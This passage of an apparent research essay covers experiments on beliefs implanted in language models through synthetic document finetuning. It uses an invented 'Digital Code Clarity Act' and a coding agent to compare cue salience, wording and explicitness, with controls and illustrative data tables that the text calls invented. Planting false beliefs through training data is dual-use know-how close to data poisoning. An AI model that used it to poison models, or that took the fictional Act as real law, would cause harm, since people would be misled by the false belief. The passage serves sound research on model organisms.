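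The psychologists also had to rule out guessing, since a student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. On a list of 24 words in groups of four, students given category names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words than students without them. Using tables of common word associations, the researchers estimated that guessing would make only about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7. To rule out guessing in a model, a no-belief control measures how many loops the cue produces when the model has no belief to recall.

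How strongly a cue is associated with a word doesn't fully determine how well it helps people recall that word. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) had students study words such as BLACK next to a weakly related word, "train". Students recalled 18.3 of 24 words with these weak cues on two lists, and the researchers then changed the test without warning. Students with no cues recalled 7.1 words. Students who saw a strongly related word they hadn't studied, such as "white", recalled about 5.5, which was not significantly different. The researchers took this as support for encoding specificity, the hypothesis that a cue works only if the person stored the word in relation to that cue.

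The strict version of this hypothesis is doubtful. In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, which lacked the two earlier lists, strong cues helped people who had studied with weak ones (13.9 words against 10.7), and a later experiment by other researchers also found a benefit. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the circumstances of learning affect which cues work. In a 1973 experiment by the same two psychologists, people who had studied WATER next to "whisky" later produced "water" when asked for words related to "lake", but often failed to recognize it as a word they had studied. They recognized 24 percent of the studied words they had produced, but recalled 63 percent when they saw the original cues.

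For a model trained with SDF, the synthetic documents are the circumstances of learning. The DOCTAG prefix is a close parallel, because the model learns the fact with the prefix present and brings it up less without it. If the documents about the Act mostly discuss fines and certification, a file that mentions certification might be a better cue than one that mentions readable code, even though readability is closer to the law's purpose. Experimenters should therefore check which words and topics their documents contain before deciding that one cue is stronger than another.

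A cue can also resemble the documents and still be ineffective. Nairne (2002) argues in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match* that a closer match between cue and memory can improve recall, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and that how well the cue picks out the target matters more. For example, "EU regulation" might appear in every document about the Act, but it would fit data protection law just as well.

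The analogy is limited because Tulving and Pearlstone's students forgot that "cannon" had been on the list, not that a cannon is a weapon. That is memory for an event, whereas an agent's knowledge of the Act is more like general knowledge. A model also has no separate record of each document that it could look up. *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) makes the comparison more formal by treating the prompt as a cue to an associative memory, a system that completes a whole pattern from part of it. The paper shows that one step of retrieval in such a memory can take the same mathematical form as attention, the operation by which a language model weighs the parts of its prompt. However, its experiments varied worked examples in the prompt, so they are not evidence about how a model reaches a fact in its weights. The memory research is most useful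 here for its experimental designs and for suggesting hypotheses about which cues will work.

### Edits that change more than salience

The sentence in the release notes is "This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act." If an experimenter adds "which requires explicit loops", the agent no longer needs to recall anything. That addition obviously gives the agent information, but the original sentence does too, because the agent could not have learned in training that the Act applies to this service. A workspace with the sentence therefore differs from one without it in both salience and information.

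One solution is to include the sentence in every version and change only where it appears. Another is to train the model on documents in which the Act covers all software sold in the EU, and to make clear in every version that this service is sold there. Naming the Act then reminds the agent of something it already has enough information to conclude.

An edit can also make the belief matter more. Suppose the notes add that the release will fail if its code breaks the Act. An agent that had already recalled the Act but dismissed it as trivial might now comply. This is hard to distinguish from better recall, because the copy that learned the opposite requirement would also respond, by writing more comprehensions. The contrastive gap would grow just as if both copies had recalled the Act more often.

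Difficulty changes when the cue saves the agent work. The notes might name the file and line where the new function belongs, so the agent gets from the Act to the code in three steps instead of twenty, with fewer chances to make a mistake or lose track of the requirement. Such help matters little when the Act requires loops, which any coding agent can write, but it would matter a great deal if the Act required a formal proof that each function is correct and the more noticeable cue also mentioned a tool for writing proofs.

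A sentence that appears five times is a less clear case. Repetition adds no new claim about the Act, and it can increase attention to the sentence mechanically. In a simplified form of Zhao's model, in which all the other passages in the prompt match the model's current query equally well, the share of attention that goes to t identical copies of a passage among M passages is

w = 1 / (1 + c(M − t)/t),

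where c is a number below 1 that shrinks as the repeated passage matches the query better than the others do. With 100 other passages and c = 0.01, a single copy gets half of the attention and five copies get 83 percent. Real models have many layers of attention, and the copies would not be identical once the model had processed their surroundings, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

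But an agent may infer that someone who writes a sentence five times probably wants it taken seriously. How likely this is depends on how the repetition seems to have come about. If the sentence is in a licence header that a tool adds to every file, five copies mean only that the agent has opened five files. Five copies in one handwritten paragraph look like insistence, and an experimenter should treat them as a change in what the cue conveys.

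### Five controls

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for a rise in the number of loops.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No-belief control | Shows the same cue to a model that never learned about the Act | The cue's wording encourages loops by itself |
| Opposite-belief copy | Shows the same cue to a copy that learned the Act requires comprehensions | Any reminder of the Act encourages loops, whatever the Act requires |
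| Stated-fact control | Writes the requirement out at the point of decision, under every version of the cue | The cue changes what the agent does with the fact after recalling it |
| Unrelated cue | Replaces the sentence with an equally conspicuous one on another subject | Any conspicuous notice changes the agent's coding style |
| Noticing check | Records whether the agent opened the file and can report the sentence | The agent never took in the cue, so a flat result says nothing about recall |

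The best no-belief control is a model trained with SDF on a different subject. The original model also lacks the belief, but it has none of SDF's side effects.

The opposite-belief copy is still necessary because a model that has never read about the Act has no associations with it. Reading documents about a law on clear code might make both trained copies more likely to write slow, spelled-out code whenever the law comes up. In that case, even the copy that learned to prefer comprehensions would write more loops, while the no-belief control would behave as usual.

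The stated-fact control is the one that detects the problem with the warning about a failed release. Once the agent has been told the requirement, noticing the file and recalling the Act should hardly matter. If the agent still writes more loops with one version of the cue than with another, the versions differ in relevance, credibility or difficulty. Running the control with only one version shows that the agent can follow the rule, but can't reveal these differences.

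The unrelated cue should match the relevant one in length, position and legal tone, as in "This service falls under the Coastal Shipping Fees Act." This is because any legal notice may make an agent more careful and lead it to write its code out step by step.

The noticing check is hard to interpret. The log of opened files is reliable, and reading it doesn't disturb the run. But if the more noticeable cue works by getting the agent to open the file, analysing only the runs in which it did so would remove part of the effect. Asking the agent about the sentence could remind it of the cue, so the question has to come after the code is finished. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the agent can find the sentence in its prompt, not that it used the sentence while writing.

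A related problem arises in memory research when people recall a word but leave it off their answer sheet because they aren't sure of it. *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory* (2005) discusses a method that compares people who may leave answers blank with people who must fill in every one. The comparison separates retrieving a word from judging whether it is correct and from deciding whether to report it. An experimenter could do something similar by stopping some runs just before the agent writes the function and asking it which rules apply. If the agent names the Act's requirement much more often in these runs than it follows the requirement in undisturbed runs, it may be recalling the requirement without acting on it. The question may also have prompted the recall, so these runs give an upper estimate of how often the agent recalls the requirement unprompted.

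### When the answer depends on the scale

Suppose an experimenter compares a plain cue that gives the Act's full name with an obscure cue that gives only its initials and a register number. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Loops with plain cue | Loops with obscure cue | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.69 |
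| No-belief control | 25% | 5% | 20 | 1.85 |
| Stated-fact control (trained model) | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 |

The plain cue also increases loops in the no-belief control, presumably because it contains the word "clarity". The increase is 40 percentage points in the trained model and 20 in the control, so the other 20 points seem to depend on the belief. In log-odds, though, the effect is slightly smaller in the trained model, which leaves no extra increase to attribute to the belief. The cue multiplies the odds of a loop by about 5.4 in the trained model and by about 6.3 in the control.

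Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how influences on the code combine. Whatever else the agent has learned, subtracting percentage points assumes that the word "clarity" adds the same number of loops per hundred functions, while subtracting log-odds assumes that it multiplies the odds of a loop by the same factor. These four percentages are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

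The stages suggest a third way to combine them. Suppose a loop can come about in two independent ways, either from habit and wording, with the probability b seen in the no-belief control, or from the belief, with probability a. The total rate is then b + (1 − b)a, and so

a = (rate − b)/(1 − b).

This gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 for the plain cue and (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.26 for the obscure one. By this estimate, the belief is more than twice as likely to produce a loop with the plain cue as with the obscure one.

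An experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the results could therefore report a large effect, a moderate one or none, and could defend any of these choices. So the experimenter has to choose the scale before the runs and explain why influences should be expected to combine in the way that scale implies. Højmark and colleagues used log-odds because they were averaging across different features, and that reason doesn't automatically apply to a test of whether a cue works through a belief.

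Designing the cues so that the choice of scale makes no difference is better still. If the no-belief control writes loops 15 percent of the time with either cue, then an increase in the trained model counts as an effect of the belief on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. The same is true if the opposite-belief copy writes fewer loops with the plain cue while the trained copy writes more. Cues can be tested on the no-belief control first, and those that change its behaviour reworded. Renaming the law the Digital Code Act before generating the documents would probably have removed much of the problem.

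In the stated-fact control, the agent is given the requirement with both cues, but it writes loops 30 percentage points more often with the plain cue. This is probably because the statement refers to the Digital Code Clarity Act and the obscure file contains only initials, so the agent doesn't always realize that the law covers the service. The obscure cue is therefore less informative as well as less noticeable. This also limits how much better recall could help with the obscure cue, since the agent writes loops only 60 percent of the time even when given the rule.

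How much is left for salience again depends on the scale. In log-odds, the difference between the cues is larger with the fact stated (1.79) than without it (1.69). The calculation from the stages leaves more for salience. It turns the stated-fact rates into probabilities of 0.87 and 0.58. If stating the fact makes noticing and recall practically certain, dividing 0.60 by 0.87 and 0.26 by 0.58 gives the chance that the agent completed both stages unaided, about 69 percent with the plain cue and 45 percent with the obscure one. That difference is real if the assumptions hold, but a cleaner experiment would not need them. It would keep the Act's full name in both files and put it somewhere less visible in one.

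### Prominence as evidence of importance

One could argue that no manipulation can change salience alone, even with the wording fixed. People tend to put important things where others will see them, and a model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn this. A rational reader who knows it should think a prominent sentence more important, which affects whether the reader judges it relevant to the task. Making a cue more prominent would therefore always change its judged relevance, as well as noticing and recall.

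The argument is sound for ordinary documents, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose writers place 60 percent of important notices and 20 percent of unimportant ones at the top of a file. Finding a notice at the top then multiplies the odds that it is important by 0.6/0.2 = 3. A reader who would otherwise have put the probability that it is important at 50 percent should now put it at 75 percent.

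In a related view from psychology, Eitam and Higgins, in *Motivation in Mental Accessibility* (2010), distinguish ideas stimulated by something in the environment from ideas that are active, or able to influence thought and action. They argue that an idea's relevance to a person's motives largely determines whether it goes from stimulated to active. In one study they review, words about socializing affected how much effort people made only if those people valued socializing. On this account, relevance matters before an idea becomes active, so recall and the judgement of relevance may not be separate stages. However, the evidence comes from people, and much of it from priming experiments, a field in which several prominent results later failed to replicate. It is a reason to test whether the stages are separate in a model, but not a strong reason to expect that they aren't.

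Prominence is evidence of importance only if importance could have caused it. If a tool sorts notices alphabetically, an important notice is no more likely to be at the top than an unimportant one, so a rational reader learns nothing about a notice's importance from its position. An experimenter can therefore make a cue prominent for a visible reason unrelated to importance, such as alphabetical order or a header that appears in every file.

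This answers the argument about rational readers, but a model might treat the top of a file as important out of habit, even in an alphabetical list. The stated-fact control helps somewhat to detect this habit, which should make the agent follow the stated rule more often when the file's own mention of the Act is at the top. But the control could miss the habit, because stating a rule at the point of decision strongly suggests that it matters, and the position of the file's mention may then make no further difference.

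A more sensitive test is to vary salience and relevance separately in the same experiment. Higgins and Brendl (1995), in *Accessibility and Applicability*, did something like this with people's impressions of a stranger. They varied whether participants had recently been reminded of the concept "conceited" and how well the concept fitted the stranger's behaviour. For the coding agent, the synthetic documents could explain that the Act exempts test scripts, and half of the tasks could ask for a test script. If a more prominent cue only makes the agent more likely to consider the Act, loops should increase in the covered code and stay roughly the same in the exempt code. If the agent treats prominence as a reason to apply the Act, loops should increase in both kinds of code. The test requires the model to have learned the exemption about as well as the rule, which the experimenter can check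 with direct questions.

The objection would still apply to some manipulations. Writers nearly always use capital letters and the word "IMPORTANT" to get readers' attention, and it is hard to invent a believable reason for them that is unrelated to importance. It is much easier to come up with such a reason for a sentence's position.

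## Wording: shared words and shared meaning

The release notes in the running example can refer to the Act by its full name or describe it as Europe's statute on readable software. The full name repeats words that appear throughout the agent's training documents, while the description conveys roughly the same thing in other words. Lexical match is the overlap in words between the cue and the knowledge. Semantic match is their overlap in meaning, whatever the words. An experimenter can change either one by rewriting a single sentence, which makes wording the easiest property of a cue to vary. It is harder to tell what the new wording has changed.

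### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of lexical match is the Jaccard overlap. It treats each text as a set of words, leaves out common ones such as "the" and "under", and divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose the knowledge is "The Digital Code Clarity Act requires programmers to build lists with explicit for-loops." This sentence has ten content words.

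| Cue | Content words | Shared with the knowledge | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act. | 6 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| This service falls under Europe's statute on readable software. | 6 | 0 | 0/16 = 0 |

The measure misses synonyms, so a description can score 0 and still be related to the Act. It also ignores word order. "The Act requires loops and bans comprehensions" and "The Act requires comprehensions and bans loops" contain the same words and score 1, although they state opposite laws. A variable named `digitalCodeClarity` counts as one unfamiliar word unless the experimenter splits it up.

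Texts that are highly relevant to each other often share few words. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) matches descriptions of household tasks with records of how an agent carried out earlier ones. In 45 percent of the highly relevant matches, the Jaccard overlap was below 0.05. Word overlap and relevance had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.40, so overlap accounted for at most 16 percent of the variation in relevance.

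With trained knowledge, it is also unclear what to compare the cue with. A synthetic document of 2,200 tokens might contain 600 different content words, so a six-word cue would score only 0.01 against it even if all six words appeared there. The share of the cue's words that occur in the documents is more informative. But millions of tokens of training text about a European software law would certainly include "Europe" and "software", so the description's score of 0 applies only to one sentence and not to the training data.

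One remedy is to use some words only in the cue and keep them out of the documents. Apollo Research gives its document generator a list of things to leave out, which it introduced after finding the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic data. A similar list could keep "statute" and "readable" out of the documents about the Act. Searching the finished documents would show whether it worked.

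For semantic match, researchers usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Embedding similarity is high for many synonyms, but it also tends to be high for texts that share words or a general topic. The two opposite laws about loops would probably score as very similar. Scores also depend on the embedding model, which is rarely the model under test. Chroma, which makes a search database, varied the similarity between questions and answers in a 2025 report on 18 language models. According to ZenML's account of that report, Chroma measured similarity with five embedding models so that the result depended less on any one of them. For a cue experiment, it would also help to have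 people judge, without seeing the results, which law each sentence refers to.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of measure to reminders in conversations. In three of its five categories, more than 94 percent of the pairs shared no content words.

### Shared words in the wrong order

A cue can repeat the words of a trained fact and still fail to make a model recall it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each set contained 30 facts with 30 paraphrases each, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

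| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" shares almost all its words with the training sentence. Yet GPT-3 was no more likely to produce Daphne Barrington's name than a random other name from the training data. Paraphrases did not help, nor did increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

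Berglund and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Llama models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. Each instruction had the same content whether it put the question or the answer first, but the models followed more than 80 percent of the question-first instructions and less than 7 percent of the answer-first ones.

A test on real celebrities gave a less extreme result. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

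These models are old, and later work shows that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. Some training methods hide words and have the model predict them from the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such methods help if the model has to predict the entity that the reversed question will ask for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact it could use in both. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy for ordinary next-token models that only adds regularization to the training data.

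The direction matters for the coding agent because the release notes and the task require recall in opposite directions. When a cue names the Act, the agent has to recall the requirement, which is the order in "The Act requires explicit loops." A request for a function that returns a list requires the agent to start from the code and recall the law. If most documents put the law first, the agent might easily recall the requirement once it sees the Act's name, but rarely think of the Act while writing a list. SDF documents are far more varied than Berglund and colleagues' single sentences and probably contain both orders, so the problem should be less severe, but counting how often each order occurs would still be worthwhile.

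*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every reversal is valid. If the Act requires explicit loops, loops are a way to comply with it, but code containing loops doesn't necessarily fall under it. An agent that brought up the Act whenever it saw a loop would be overgeneralizing.

All this applies to knowledge in the weights, but when the original sentence is in the prompt, models can usually reverse it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) see this contrast as one case of a more general limit. They argue that a model applies what it learned in training only to the extent that the current task cues it, explicitly or by association. They acknowledge exceptions in which models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually at low rates. On this account, the o3 checkpoints' failure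 to use facts they could state is fairly ordinary, and a better cue should help.

### Distance in meaning

Finetuning seems to have less effect on questions that are further in meaning from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) compares two training methods, one of which trained a model on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative views. The resulting political shift was smaller on broad questions about worldview than on direct political questions, though the training also affected results on a test for gender bias.

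In the other, the model learned from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. SDF changed the sentiment the model expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on downstream tasks. This result is much less favourable to SDF than Slocum and colleagues' finding that agents used implanted facts at high rates. The difference may be due to the tasks. The smart-oven task forces the agent to choose a temperature, whereas a model that has read about factory farming can do many related tasks without taking a position on it.

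*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found a similar pattern after finetuning GPT-4.1 on economic material with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The largest shifts were on ideological subjects, while the model's opinions on whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

Neither study isolates semantic match, because the belief is usually less relevant to questions further in meaning from the training documents. Someone who changes their mind about taxes, for example, has no reason to change their mind about jigsaw puzzles. To separate similarity from relevance, an experimenter would have to keep the task the same and change only how closely the cue's meaning resembles the training documents. These studies make it plausible that a cue has less effect when its meaning is further from those documents, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from weaker recall.

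### Writing the documents to fit the test

Apollo Research changed the documents instead of the cue. A document saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming may not affect how a model refactors a TypeScript service in a test. A document saying that EU compliance requires try-catch blocks when refactoring TypeScript services is closer to the task in both words and meaning. In some of Apollo's experiments, documents like this greatly improved recall. The researchers suspect that smaller models may need such help more, because larger ones tend to form concepts that depend less on the setting.

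Apollo got the largest improvement by placing the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents. But some models then gave answers that resembled raw training text and became much worse as chat assistants. Apollo has largely stopped using the method for this reason. It describes both results in general terms, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Starting each document with the test prompt works much like the DOCTAG prefix, except that the test then supplies the prefix. This is useful if the goal is to get the belief into the task by any means. But in a cue experiment, it would make the task prompt the strongest cue, so the sentence in the release notes would add little.

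If matched documents also resemble the test in format, that similarity, rather than the shared words, could account for some of the improvement. *From Style to Facts*, a study of finetuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models generalized new knowledge much better when they learned it from questions and answers than from documents or articles. To test whether the words matter, an experimenter should therefore keep the documents' format the same and change only their vocabulary.

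### Finding a sentence in a long prompt

The evidence on lexical match is more direct when the information is in the prompt. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a sentence, the needle, in a long text and ask the model about it. The question usually repeats some of the needle's words, so the model can find the needle by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles and questions with almost no words in common. For example, a needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

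Most of the tested models did well in short contexts but fell below half of their short-context score at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, dropped from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. When the question repeated the needle's own words, Llama 3.3 70B still answered almost perfectly at that length, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Questions that required one more inference, such as which character has been to the state of Saxony, were even harder.

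*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent scores for two small open-weight models. The table compares NoLiMa with QA-1, a question-answering test that doesn't remove shared words.

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
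| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 53 percent on NoLiMa and 11 percent on QA-1 as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents positions in the text, raised the model's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5 percent. This adjustment doesn't teach the model any geography, so a good part of the original failure was probably in finding the needle.

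But removing the shared words in NoLiMa also adds an inference, since the model has to connect the opera house to Dresden. Short contexts partly control for this. GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on them, which shows that it could make the inference easily when it had little text to search. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates finding the needle from using it more directly, by requiring models to cite the needle as well as answer the question. A model that cites the right sentence but answers wrongly has failed at the second step. The paper finds that the main difficulty is retrieval.

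Chroma's report is consistent with this. Its experiments varied input length while keeping task difficulty constant. According to ZenML, performance declined faster with length when the question and the hidden information were less similar.

### When "semantic" means difficult

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study of code, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use similar terms with different meanings. They define lexical recall as a model reproducing a function from its prompt word for word, and semantic recall as understanding what the function does when it runs. They hid a Python function among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, which made prompts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and placed it at 11 positions.

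The six larger models reproduced the function with more than 95 percent accuracy at every position, but predicting its output was harder. On CRUXEval, an existing set of short functions, the median model lost up to 53 percent of its best accuracy when the function was near the middle. On SemTrace, a test the researchers designed, the median loss reached 93 percent. A SemTrace function adds or subtracts arbitrary numbers to fill a list, so a model can't guess the result from a familiar pattern.

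The study doesn't vary semantic match, so this result doesn't show that models match words well and meanings badly. Each line of code had a unique key, and both tasks required the model to find the same lines by their keys. The tasks differ in what the model had to do next, which was to copy the lines when reproducing a function and to calculate with them when predicting its output.

GPT-4.1's results support this interpretation. It was almost perfect on SemTrace at every position when the numbers had two or three digits, but with four-digit numbers its accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points when the function was near the middle. Štorek and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized the simpler arithmetic. Using longer numbers was enough to produce the decline, although it makes the calculation harder while leaving the match between question and code almost unchanged.

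Difficulty alone doesn't fully explain the result either. Without the surrounding functions, the median larger model scored 86 percent on SemTrace and only 55 percent on CRUXEval's output questions, so SemTrace was the easier test until the prompt became long. The extra text apparently made it harder to collect and use many exact details. A coding agent can therefore quote a sentence from the release notes perfectly and still fail to apply it to the code.

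### What carries over to trained knowledge

A cue has to be close enough to the task for the agent to notice it among everything else in the prompt, and close enough to the trained knowledge for the agent to recall that knowledge. NoLiMa is about finding text in the prompt, so it is relevant to noticing the cue. The reversal curse and the studies of semantic distance are relevant to recall from the weights.

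Suppose an experimenter replaces the sentence about the Act with "Functions that return customer lists fall under the Digital Code Clarity Act." The words "customer" and "lists" match the request for a function, so the agent may find the sentence more easily in a long file. The law's name hasn't changed, so it matches the trained knowledge about as well as before. If the agent then writes more loops, it may have noticed the sentence more easily, or it may have learned from it that the Act covers this function. Experimenters who want to study recall should keep the cue's overlap with the task constant and reword only the part that refers to the knowledge.

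Applying NoLiMa's percentages to an implanted belief would be a mistake. When a question shares words with a sentence in the prompt, the model can use those words to find the sentence. Knowledge in the weights offers no such sentence to find, and Daphne Barrington's case shows that even a near-perfect match in words may have no effect. The prompt studies do support a weaker prediction, that a reworded cue will lose more of its effect in a long file than in a short one.

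### Crossing words with meaning

An experimenter can separate the effects of shared words and shared meaning by writing four cues, one for each combination of high and low match. The difficult combination is shared words with a different meaning. In the examples below, the coding agent works for a theatre that sells tickets, so all four sentences would be natural in its release notes.

| | Meaning close to the knowledge | Meaning far from the knowledge |
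|---|---|---|
| **Many shared words** | This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act. (0.33) | This service tests digital ticket code clarity before each act. (0.31) |
| **No shared words** | This service falls under Europe's statute on readable software. (0) | This service prints seat numbers on paper after every sale. (0) |

The numbers in brackets are Jaccard overlaps with the one-sentence statement of the knowledge. The ticket sentence has almost the same overlap as the Act's name, but it doesn't refer to a law, because "code" means a barcode and "act" means part of a play. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* includes the same kind of test. After training models on politically slanted material, the researchers asked them 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork.

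Let Δ be the contrastive gap in log-odds, with one subscript for words and one for meaning (H for high, L for low). The effect of shared words when the meaning also matches is

Δ_HH − Δ_LH,

and their effect when the meaning doesn't match is

Δ_HL − Δ_LL.

If only the Act's name makes the model recall the requirement, Δ_HH will be large and the other three gaps small. If shared meaning is enough, the name and the description will produce similar gaps. If shared words alone are enough, the ticket sentence will produce a larger gap than the sentence about seat numbers. That last result would be a reason for concern about the model organism (a model trained specially for an experiment), because it would suggest that SDF had attached the belief to a few words and not to the idea of a law.

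Differences between columns are harder to interpret than differences between rows, because only the sentences in the left column tell the agent that a law applies to the service. With the earlier remedy, an Act that covers all software sold in the EU, the law applies in all four cases. Even so, a sentence about the law may suggest that someone expects compliance, and its legal tone may change the agent's coding style. The cleanest comparison is between the two sentences that refer to the Act.

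### The extra inference

That comparison still has a weakness, because rewording can make the right action harder to reach even though the facts of the case stay fixed. An agent that reads "Europe's statute on readable software" has to work out that the phrase refers to the Digital Code Clarity Act, so part of any decline may be due to this added difficulty. The description also gives less information than the full name, because it could refer to another law. A knowledgeable model might think of the European Accessibility Act, a real law with requirements for some digital products.

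The experimenter can measure how hard this step is by showing the sentence to the trained copies in separate runs and asking which law it refers to. If they identify the Act 100 percent of the time from its name but only 60 percent of the time from the description, the description is too obscure, and the experimenter should rewrite it. If they identify it 95 percent of the time from the description but rarely act on it during the task, they can make the inference but mostly don't make it unprompted, which is much closer to a difference in salience. The question itself may help them make the connection, so a high score shows only that they can make it when asked.

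Adding a note to the workspace explaining that Europe's statute on readable software is the Digital Code Clarity Act would supply the inference the agent may have missed. But the note contains the Act's name, so it would also restore the lexical match. If the difference between the two cues then disappeared, either change could be the cause. The stated-fact control has a similar limit, because stating the requirement may also make up for the agent's failure to identify the Act.

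Another approach is to teach the model the link during training. A small number of the synthetic documents could mention that journalists call the Act "the readable software statute", while the documents that explain its requirement use only the official name. The experimenter can then ask direct questions to check that the model has learned the nickname. The nickname has lower lexical match with the requirement, and the agent no longer has to guess which law it means. The agent must still recall one more fact than if it had read the official name, so some inference remains, though it is easier and more certain.

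### Frequency, tone and length

Two wordings nearly always differ in ways unrelated to their match. Before SDF, the model had never seen the name "Digital Code Clarity Act", so the full phrase is associated with little except the synthetic documents. "Readable" and "software" occur in many other texts and could be associated with many other things. If the full name works better, it may be because it is distinctive, as we would expect from Nairne's argument about human memory. Choosing cues whose words are equally common in ordinary text only partly solves this, because an invented name made of common words is still a rare phrase.

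Tone is easier to control. "Falls under" is neutral, while "must comply with" suggests that somebody will check. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* found that the tone of the training data affected the size of the shifts, so an experimenter should keep the tone of the documents constant too. Longer cues also give the agent more to notice. The two sentences that refer to the Act both have nine words and begin with "This service falls under", so they can differ little in tone or length. "Clarity" and "readable" may each encourage loops in any model, though, so the experimenter needs the no-belief control to measure by how much.

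A crossover experiment can remove many of these differences at once. The experimenter invents two names, A and B, for the same law. One pair of opposite-belief copies trains on documents that use only A, and another pair trains on documents that use only B. Both pairs then see both names as cues, so each name matches the wording of one pair's training documents but not the other's.

Suppose the contrastive gap is the sum of a term m for the pair of models, a term c for the cue's own qualities and a term λ that is present only when the names match. Adding the two matched gaps and subtracting the two mismatched ones gives

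(m_A + c_A + λ) + (m_B + c_B + λ) − (m_A + c_B) − (m_B + c_A) = 2λ.

The terms for frequency, tone and length are all part of c, and they drop out. So do differences in how well each pair learned its belief, as long as they affect both cues equally. With invented gaps, the calculation looks like this:

| | Cue uses name A | Cue uses name B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents used name A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Documents used name B | 0.9 | 1.5 |

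The matched gaps add up to 3.5 and the mismatched gaps to 2.1, so λ is 0.7. If the experimenter had tested only the models trained on name A, the estimated effect would have been 0.8, and with only the other models it would have been 0.6.

The crossover requires four trained models instead of two, and λ still includes how hard it is to recognize an unfamiliar name. The two names should therefore be close enough in meaning that a model trained on one readily identifies the other when asked. One sentence per condition is also too few, since an odd phrase could produce the whole effect. An experimenter might write ten sentences for each name and compare the averages, treating sentences rather than runs as independent observations. A thousand runs with the same sentence give a precise estimate for that sentence, but they can't show that the result would hold for another.

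## Explicitness: how much the cue says

The cues compared so far use different words, but none states what the Digital Code Clarity Act requires. An experimenter can also vary how explicit a cue is, from a general mention of European law to a direct request for loops. This is the easiest property to change because each step takes only a few more words, but those words can give the agent the knowledge that the experiment is meant to test.

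### Six cues for one law

The ladder below again assumes that the agent learned in training that the Act covers all software sold in the EU, and that every version of the workspace mentions that the company sells this service there. Naming the Act therefore gives the agent no new information.

| Rung | Text in the release notes | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | This service runs on the company's own servers. | Nothing about the law |
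| Indirect sign | This service falls under EU software law. | Points to what the agent knows |
| Topic named | This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act. | Points to what the agent knows |
| Recall prompt | This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act. Before writing code, recall what you know about the Act. | Points to what the agent knows, and adds an instruction |
| Fact stated | This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act, which requires explicit for-loops for building lists. | Supplies the requirement |
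| Action requested | This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act. Build lists with explicit for-loops. | Supplies the action |

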